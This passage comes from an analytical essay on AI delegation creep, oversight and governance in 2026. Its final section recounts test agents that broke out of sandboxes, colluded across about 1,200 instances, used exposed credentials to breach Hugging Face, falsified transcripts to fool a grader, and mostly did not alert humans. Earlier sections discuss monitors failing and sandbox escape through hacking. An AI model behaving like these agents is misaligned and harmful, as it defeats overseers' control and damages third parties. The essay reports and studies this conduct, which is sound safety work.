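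Gwern also argues that people contribute less as systems improve. In "advanced chess", where human players team up with chess programs, the humans originally chose most of the moves. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because a human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. He concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

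Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They add that employing people brings minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, while using AI systems brings few equivalent costs. Firms and workers also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes AI more necessary later. The travel company, for example, stopped teaching its staff about fares.

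Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This objection is reasonable against a forecast about civilisation, but weaker against the narrower claim about delegation creep. Existing agents are fast enough to make a human reviewer the slow step in many jobs, so the pressure to delegate would continue even if progress stopped.

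### A game between two firms

Competing firms can face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AI systems. Suppose two firms each choose whether to restrict their agents or loosen the limits. The table gives invented figures for one firm's yearly profit in millions of euros, and the other firm faces the same choice.

| | Rival restricts | Rival loosens |
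|---|---|---|
| Firm restricts | 10 | 4 |
| Firm loosens | 14 | 7 |

If the rival keeps its limits on agents, loosening raises the firm's profit from 10 to 14. If the rival loosens its limits, doing the same raises the firm's profit from 4 to 7. Loosening is therefore more profitable whatever the rival does, so both firms loosen and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept their limits.

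Suppose a firm expects to pay a penalty for loosening its limits. A penalty above 4 makes restricting the better choice whatever its rival does, because loosening alone would then bring in less than 10 and loosening together less than 3. A penalty between 3 and 4 deters a firm whose rival has already loosened, but not one whose rival still restricts, so one of the two firms will probably loosen.

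As with the waste company, the chance of being caught matters. If a regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 40 million euros. Money a firm loses through its own accidents also counts towards the penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business, which implies that these losses will usually exceed 4 million euros. This is plausible for the travel company, which has to refund customers it sends to the wrong city, but much less plausible when the losses fall on strangers, unless liability law makes the firm pay for them.

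Better design also lowers the penalty needed to deter firms from loosening their limits. If a faster method of checking reduced the gain from loosening to 1, whatever the rival did, an expected penalty just above 1 would be enough. But as long as the limits put a firm at any disadvantage, it still gains by loosening them unless it is penalized. The case for ordinary governance therefore depends on enforcement as well as good controls.

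Firms might also restrain each other without a regulator, since they compete year after year. Each could keep its limits for as long as the other does, and loosen them permanently if the other loosens. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. Breaking it doesn't pay if the firm values profit next year at more than four sevenths (about 57%) of the same profit this year. But the arrangement only works if each firm notices when the other loosens, and the permissions a company gives its agents are usually private. It also gets harder to maintain as more firms join the market.

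### How users loosen limits with experience

The best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of them, compared with more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Part of the rise may come from users changing the default setting, which at the time required approval of every action, to suit their preferences.

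Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. The higher rate is decent evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but stepping in helps less when an action is irreversible. The study also found that on Anthropic's public interface for developers, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones.

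Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand turns, or stretches of work, grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth even when new models appeared, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Users probably also came to trust agents more and set them more ambitious tasks.

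By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent to allowing any command, and the share of users with one was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

The company responded by switching to automated review, which took effect on most plans on 14 August. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the change beyond programmers to most Claude apps the following week. Large customers were due to follow after their administrators had received notice.

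The automated check may be stricter in practice than manual approval. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught most of them. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted the check because tired engineers were starting to bypass permissions entirely. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of users may have been doing different work and an AI model graded the sessions.

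Still, the change removes people from most individual decisions, and Anthropic advertises it as a more practical way to leave an agent running for hours. Business customers who used the automated check completed about 25% more code changes than those who did not, although this may be because keener users adopted it first. A limit that weakens through habit can be replaced by a better one, but the firm that sells the agent now also designs, tests and adjusts the check.

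### Longer tasks and less human involvement

METR measures how long a task a model can complete by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic notes that, by this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. It cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR's reflects the difficulty of a task, not how long the model runs. But it concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

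That unused room is likely to attract competitors. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, so the figure shows only that the model reached the top of the reliable range. A system that fails half the time on tasks that long is also a poor candidate for unsupervised work, so the measure is better evidence that the temptation to delegate is growing than that delegation is safe.

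### When agents write more than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests and used records of AI use to compare each developer's output before and after they started using the tools.

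Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of this rise reflects other changes at the company. After adjusting for everything that affected all staff in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. They consider even that close to a best case, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not cap spending.

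Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Once review has weakened, a steady merge rate is little evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers accept bad code too. The reversal rate may also miss a hidden security flaw for years.

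This is delegation creep with little sign of competition. The target measured output but not review, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically. The target rewarded teams that managed with less human review, though nobody had asked for less.

Open-source projects show a more uneven pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the researchers gave every contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. People who run fleets of agents already received less review than others in early 2024, when their rate was about 50%. It has since fallen below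 30%, and agents seem to have widened the difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. About two thirds of these pull requests came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Contributors with little ownership got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern in purely human work. A careful project would presumably check newcomers more.

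### One engineer and 64 agents

The rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, is a striking case of stretched supervision. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Sumner, describes how agents translated more than half a million lines of its code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. He ran about 50 automated workflows with up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, at a cost of around $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result.

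The final change added just over a million lines. Sumner would have had to read about 190 lines a minute to finish them in 11 eight-hour working days. He read a good deal of the code but mostly supervised the process. For each agent writing code, at least two others looked for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning. When he found a recurring problem, he changed the instructions and left the agents to correct the code. Early on, for example, agents overwrote each other's work, and some put empty functions in place of ones that would not compile.

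The new version worked fairly well. It passed the existing test suite on all six kinds of computer it had to support, and Sumner reports that the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will increasingly specify and supervise work that AI systems do. But Bun had an old version to compare the new one with and tests containing more than a million individual checks, advantages that most deployments lack. A travel company, for example, has no comparable way to check whether an agent has treated a customer properly.

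### How far firms have committed themselves

Once a firm has built its work around agents, it becomes hard to go back to working without them. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, so without it many programmers would have to relearn how to do half their week's work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

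Elsewhere, organisations are less committed to agents. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with yearly revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. These are percentages of respondents (595 at the larger organisations and 1,035 at the smaller ones), so they don't translate exactly into shares of firms. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT and only 3% in manufacturing.

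The survey doesn't show whether these firms loosened any limits, since a firm can use many agents and restrict them all tightly. Smaller organisations also didn't follow the leaders within the year, which fits poorly with the simple view that competition forces everyone to follow. Overall, there is much better evidence that people relax limits to save themselves effort than that they do so because a rival did. Competition between firms is clearest among the AI companies themselves.

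### Looser and tighter limits in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause the development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the reasoning in the two-firm game. A company with a large lead can restrict itself alone without falling behind, but a company without a lead would be accepting the payoff of 4.

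The summer's breaches had the opposite effect, leading OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an agent in training at OpenAI got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

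Later that month, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| 2026 | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | |
| August | Claude Code stops asking for approval by default | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training |
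| September | | OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October | Anthropic extends automated approval to most Claude apps | |

The entries in the table differ in kind. Automated approval concerns what customers' agents are allowed to do, and may even make them safer, while the pauses concern what the companies do with their own models. But the table doesn't show the steady loosening of limits that the simplest version of delegation creep would predict.

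The August pauses are weak evidence that limits hold, because they came after agents had broken into other organisations' computers. They were also short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, and less than four weeks later it paused again. The September pause is more encouraging, because OpenAI reacted within days to a chatbot query that did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face. The company had apparently become willing to stop over less serious incidents.

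The shelved release is the best evidence for the optimistic view. OpenAI gave up a product launch because of a test result, before any customer could use the model and while rivals continued to release theirs. But keeping a model from the public doesn't stop the company from running it internally, and an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI also made the decision itself and can reverse it.

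In the two-firm game, a scandal works like a temporary penalty. For some months after a breach, an AI company would lose customers, staff and political goodwill if it had another, and the expected penalty for loosening limits may well rise above 4. The penalty falls again as attention moves elsewhere, unless a law or regulator keeps it high. The auditors that companies agreed in December to hire under the White House accord can't keep it high alone, because a model that fails an audit may stay on sale. A similar result in a year without breaches, when a rival is about to release a comparable model, would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's restraint.

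## Whether the case depends on denying superhuman strategic capability

A company that keeps every limit in place could still lose control of an agent that is better at getting around limits than the company is at designing them. Such an agent would need strategic capability, which is skill at planning against opponents, including anticipating and working around their countermeasures, as a burglar does when he waits for the guards to change shifts. Fast calculation alone doesn't provide this skill. If agents became much better at it than any group of people, many of the controls that work today might fail. Whether the case for ordinary governance has to deny that possibility depends on how much the case claims.

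### Three versions of the case

People who call agents governable may mean today's agents, agents about as good at strategy as humans, or agents of any capability. Each broader claim requires all the support the narrower one does, and more.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Agents are governable now | Known controls work on present agents, and laws or incentives make companies use them |
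| Agents stay governable while they are roughly human-level at strategy | Controls also hold against skilled opponents that work fast and in large numbers, and institutions keep up |
| Agents stay governable at any capability | Controls also hold against an agent that plans better than everyone who maintains them, or no such agent can exist |

The claim about today's agents does not depend on any assumption about superhuman strategy, and it is the least disputed. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can outperform people at a wide variety of tasks. The co-authors include people who wrote AI 2027, so the two camps mostly disagree about what happens later.

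Banks' experience gives some support to the claim about human-level agents. Banks have long had to control clever employees who might steal, so they audit the books and don't let the same person both approve and send a payment. Agents would be harder to control than equally skilled employees because thousands of copies can work at once and the threat of prison wouldn't deter them. But someone who defends the claim can accept this and ask for tighter controls. The claim covers only human-level agents, so defending it doesn't require denying that superhuman agents are possible.

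Narayanan and Kapoor mostly defend this middle claim. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but not "superintelligent". They write "We do not know" about what comes after that. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They also think AI would be much easier to control if it turns out not to be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI.

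*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), makes the broadest of the three claims, that people can choose to keep AI a tool "regardless of capability level". This claim rests on a distinction between capability and power.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify one's environment. Capability belongs to the AI system, but power depends on how people design the system's environment. They illustrate this with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Some of what he describes are abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. He also describes the system acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, which it can do only if people let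 it. On this view, a brilliant system with no network connection and no money could design a factory but could not order the materials to build it.

Loss of control would then take two steps. A system's growing capability would have to give it great power, and the system would have to use that power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They say people who worry about superintelligence have little hope of preventing the first step and so try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would mainly try to prevent the first step, by controlling how much power AI systems get.

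The same distinction leads Narayanan and Kapoor to reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which people can no longer stay in control. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project scientists could tell when they had succeeded because the bomb exploded and had an immediate effect on the world. Nobody will be able to recognise AGI this way, since it has more than 20 definitions and a system's effects depend on what people connect it to. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no reason why companies' incentives to supervise AI would suddenly disappear when a system passed some arbitrary threshold.

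This is a good argument against treating an announcement of AGI as an emergency, but it doesn't show that control is feasible at every level of capability. Even if capability rises gradually and passes no special threshold, an agent could still become able to defeat its limits. The level at which this happens may differ from one deployment to another, and an agent may reach it without anyone noticing.

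AI Snake Oil also concedes one important exception, that AI systems might be able to improve themselves without limit. It says this could suddenly change their effects, and it recommends early warning systems. This is consistent with Narayanan's AI as Normal Technology keynote, where he said the whole framework holds unless some discontinuity intervenes.

### The dispute over superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason for doubting that superhuman agents will overwhelm people's controls. They think superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is incoherent, because intelligence is poorly defined and nobody can place different species on a single scale. Human bodies and brains have changed little since prehistoric times, yet people can now alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor credit this to knowledge and tools, and they regard AI as another tool. They therefore compare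 AI with people using AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. Narayanan ended his 2026 keynote with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence".

They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a person can add little to a program's moves. But they think few real-world tasks depend on speed, and that engineers already know how to handle those that do. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automated tools do the fast work while people control the whole system.

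The AI Futures Project answers the charge of incoherence by citing a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether one measures length or width, but a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible measure. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

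The reply answers the claim that the idea makes no sense. The dispute about control doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. An agent that was much better than its overseers at finding flaws in software, predicting their reactions and persuading them would be dangerous even if it was bad at writing novels. The comparison between agents and people who use AI is harder to dismiss, because the people guarding against agents will certainly have AI tools.

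### An opponent with the skill of an intelligence service

The AI Futures Project values outside controls mainly as a way to buy time. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find better solutions. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens to explain why the same controls would later fail against much more capable AI. In the joke, a computer user's adversary is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or someone else. A good password and caution about strange emails will probably stop other attackers but are useless against Mossad, which would get the data another way, for instance by replacing the target's phone with a lethal copy.

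Ordinary computer security can rely on assumptions that fail against such an opponent:

- Some of the defender's tools are certainly on the defender's side. Nobody worries that a spam filter is plotting against them.
- Attackers will spend less on any one victim than a state could.
- Criminals may escape justice for a while, but they won't overthrow the legal system that forbids their crimes.

Intelligence services can't make these assumptions, so they also try to find out whether their own people are loyal. The CIA may have excellent computer security and still worry that an employee is a Russian spy. The AI Futures Project concludes that a superintelligent agent's aims would matter more than the security measures around it, and that the best defence is to avoid creating a hostile one.

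The comparison with Mossad fits an agent that already has its own money and computers better than one still running on its developer's machines. Mossad has a budget, a staff and a country to retreat to, and its targets can't switch it off. A developer can stop an agent, put it through the same situation a thousand times and compare what it does. The developer loses these advantages if the agent moves to machines the developer doesn't control. Intelligence services also don't rely on loyalty alone. They apply the principle of least privilege by restricting each officer to the secrets the job requires. Their practice is therefore a reason to care about an agent's aims while still limiting what it can do.

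### Power that an agent gets for itself

Capability and power are distinct, but an agent may be able to use its capability to gain power. For example, a company might let an agent pay invoices, but only to suppliers on an approved list. If the agent gets better at matching invoices to orders, its power stays the same, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But if it got better at persuasion, it might convince a clerk to add a false supplier to the list. If it had network access and got better at hacking, it might find a flaw in the bank's software. If it got better at planning, it might wait to act until the clerk who asks difficult questions was on holiday.

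The company never decided to give the agent any of this power. It designed the agent's environment, but that environment includes unintended flaws and people who can be persuaded. The distinction is therefore accurate about the power an agent starts with, but how much more it can get depends on its capability and on how hard its limits are to defeat. The Keep the Future Human website advertises an essay by Anthony Aguirre whose subtitle expresses the most extreme form of this worry, that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it.

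As agents become more capable, the limits that hold up best are those that don't depend on judging whether a request looks acceptable. An agent with no network connection can't hack a bank, however skilled it is, and an agent that nobody listens to can't persuade anyone. A deployer could rely increasingly on isolation, but a very capable agent is most useful when it has many connections and people follow its advice.

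Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that people could choose to withhold power from AI agents at almost any level of capability. But they would give up more by doing so as agents improved, and the firms most tempted to loosen the limits would have to keep choosing not to.

### The prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor support their view of human ability with two testable predictions. One is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are most confident about this for teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They reason that chance plays a large part in such events and that people already forecast them about as well as possible.

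The AI Futures Project agrees that chance sets a limit, but sees no reason why the best people should already have reached it. An observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The political scientist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", people who consistently forecast better than others in tournaments. Teams of superforecasters and better ways of combining their estimates followed.

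By July 2026, AI had roughly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark, including the leading system, built by the company Cassi AI. On questions taken from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no identified system had done before. On questions generated from public data, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table.

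These results don't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. The Forecasting Research Institute says its data fit AI matching superforecasters better than AI outperforming them. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The questions cover share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia as well as politics and conflict. The human benchmark is the median of separate forecasts, not the work of a team with tools. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should be a fairer test.

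Other evidence is weaker or less relevant. *AI forecasting in 2026* follows AI entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. In spring 2026, one of them ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, but it also ranked 33rd among just the 54 who answered most of the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relies partly on people's own reports that their systems were beating prediction markets and the stock market, and people whose systems lose money have less reason to report their results. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest to predict which of 30 crowdfunding projects would raise the most. The best AI models did better than 346 managers and three investors, but the contest did not involve geopolitics.

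Even if the prediction continues to hold, it offers limited reassurance about control. Elections are hard to predict because they depend on millions of people and a good deal of luck. It is much easier to predict whether a tired reviewer will approve the next request, particularly for a system that has seen thousands of earlier approvals.

### The prediction about persuasion

The other prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay stresses self-interest. It criticizes an earlier test, in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. Such a test reveals little about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

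The largest relevant study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

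Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters still lost, by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Normally it sent 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 factual claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when restricted. The number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims.

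In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers reached again, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

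None of these experiments tests the prediction as worded. People who change their opinion of a policy in a survey give up nothing. Giving away part of a pound costs them very little, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected a test of this kind that used a smaller sum. The debaters were trained, but each argued alone and without automated help during the conversation.

The study does count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI should not have beaten world champions at changing people's opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but here it seems to explain most of AI's advantage. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much to allow for people's limited patience.

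The wording about self-interest also leaves out much of what matters for control. A clerk who adds a false supplier to the approved list risks his employer's money, not his own, and may believe he is doing his job. An agent can get past him just by making a bad request seem reasonable. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people thought the persuader had made things up.

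But the study also suggests that a deployer could make an agent less persuasive, at little expense, by limiting how much and how fast it writes to the people who review its requests. In the experiments, these limits reduced AI's persuasiveness to that of a coached elite debater, which could still be enough to get a fraudulent invoice approved.

### Oversight as models improve

Some kinds of oversight already seem to be getting harder, although no agent has shown superhuman strategic capability in all areas. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, is harder to monitor. If a monitor can't follow a model's reasoning, it has to rely more on the model's actions, and may discover a harmful plan only when the agent carries it out. In September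 2026, OpenAI also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale, which none of its earlier models had reached.

The Critical rating describes what Astra can do and doesn't imply hostile aims. The rating matters here because hacking is one of the most direct ways to turn capability into power. A sandbox is software, so a model that is very good at finding flaws in software may find them in its sandbox.

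These findings are a problem for both the broadest claim and the claim about human-level agents. Strategic capability consists of several skills, and models may develop the ones that matter most for control first. A model may therefore be difficult to test, monitor and confine even if it is no better than a superforecaster at predicting politics.

### Defenders with the same tools

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that progress in AI also helps people defend against it. Companies can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed programs unusual inputs to see what breaks. An agent's developer can also examine its internal workings, while an outside attacker usually can't examine the defender's. And simpler, more reliable AI systems could supervise more capable ones. If defence improves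 as fast as attack, stronger controls might have replaced today's by the time an agent could defeat them.

This reply is strong as long as people can check the tools they use for defence. But defenders also have to adopt those tools in time, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect organisations to adapt slowly. An AI company can start using a better monitor the day it is ready, but a hospital may take years to replace software the monitor has shown to be unsafe, and a capable agent could attack that software in the meantime.

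Agents would be harder to supervise if they became much better at strategy than people. A simple supervisor that people trust may miss what a more capable agent is doing. A supervisor built on an equally capable model may notice more, but it could share the agent's flaws or have aims of its own, and its users might be unable to tell. If people can only accept its verdicts, as chess players now accept a program's moves, control depends on whether the supervisor serves their interests.

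The broadest version of the case therefore has to rely on alignment unless it denies that agents with superhuman strategic capability will exist, or requires them to be kept so isolated that they are of little use. For example, if a bank's staff can't follow what two AI systems are doing and let one approve the other's transfers, the bank is relying on the approving system's aims, much as the CIA relies on its officers' loyalty.

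## What the agent breaches of 2026 show

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 misunderstood how OpenAI was grading them, and some wrecked their own work with failed experiments. Although they were not superhuman strategists, they got out of a closed test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had done it.

### A test with impossible tasks

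OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use. The other was an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to obtain a secret string of characters, called a flag, as proof that it succeeded. OpenAI reports that it ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the open internet. It had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities.

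Many of the tasks probably had no solution. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness, and in OpenAI's testing no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task and turned to forbidden methods more often the longer they worked.

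### From a request for help to an attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company.

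On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were fetching software from the same internal package store and that it could leave short messages there, so it posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

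Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. They held back because they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, but much of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool one.

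One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. The agents set up mailboxes and a system of holds and vetoes, and began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. The coordination was uneven. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when nobody answered.

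On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them. The next day, agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was building. They gained administrator-level control over part of the company's computing systems and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions.

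Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the grader worked. That was the main goal of about 60% of the 100 agents they looked at, all of which joined at the busiest time. Roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the agents' goals, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

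Most of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators think some outside process shut them down, though OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day.

### What the agents knew

Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

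Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did. If 700 employees had spent days breaking into another company, somebody would probably have refused publicly, told a manager or called a journalist.

The agents falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators examined. These were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated grader. The agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people, although the investigators cannot rule out that they missed better-hidden cases.

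The investigation has other limits. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, although they report no undisclosed removals that mattered to their conclusions. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training, and the main evidence on those questions is OpenAI's own report.

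### Who noticed, and how long it took

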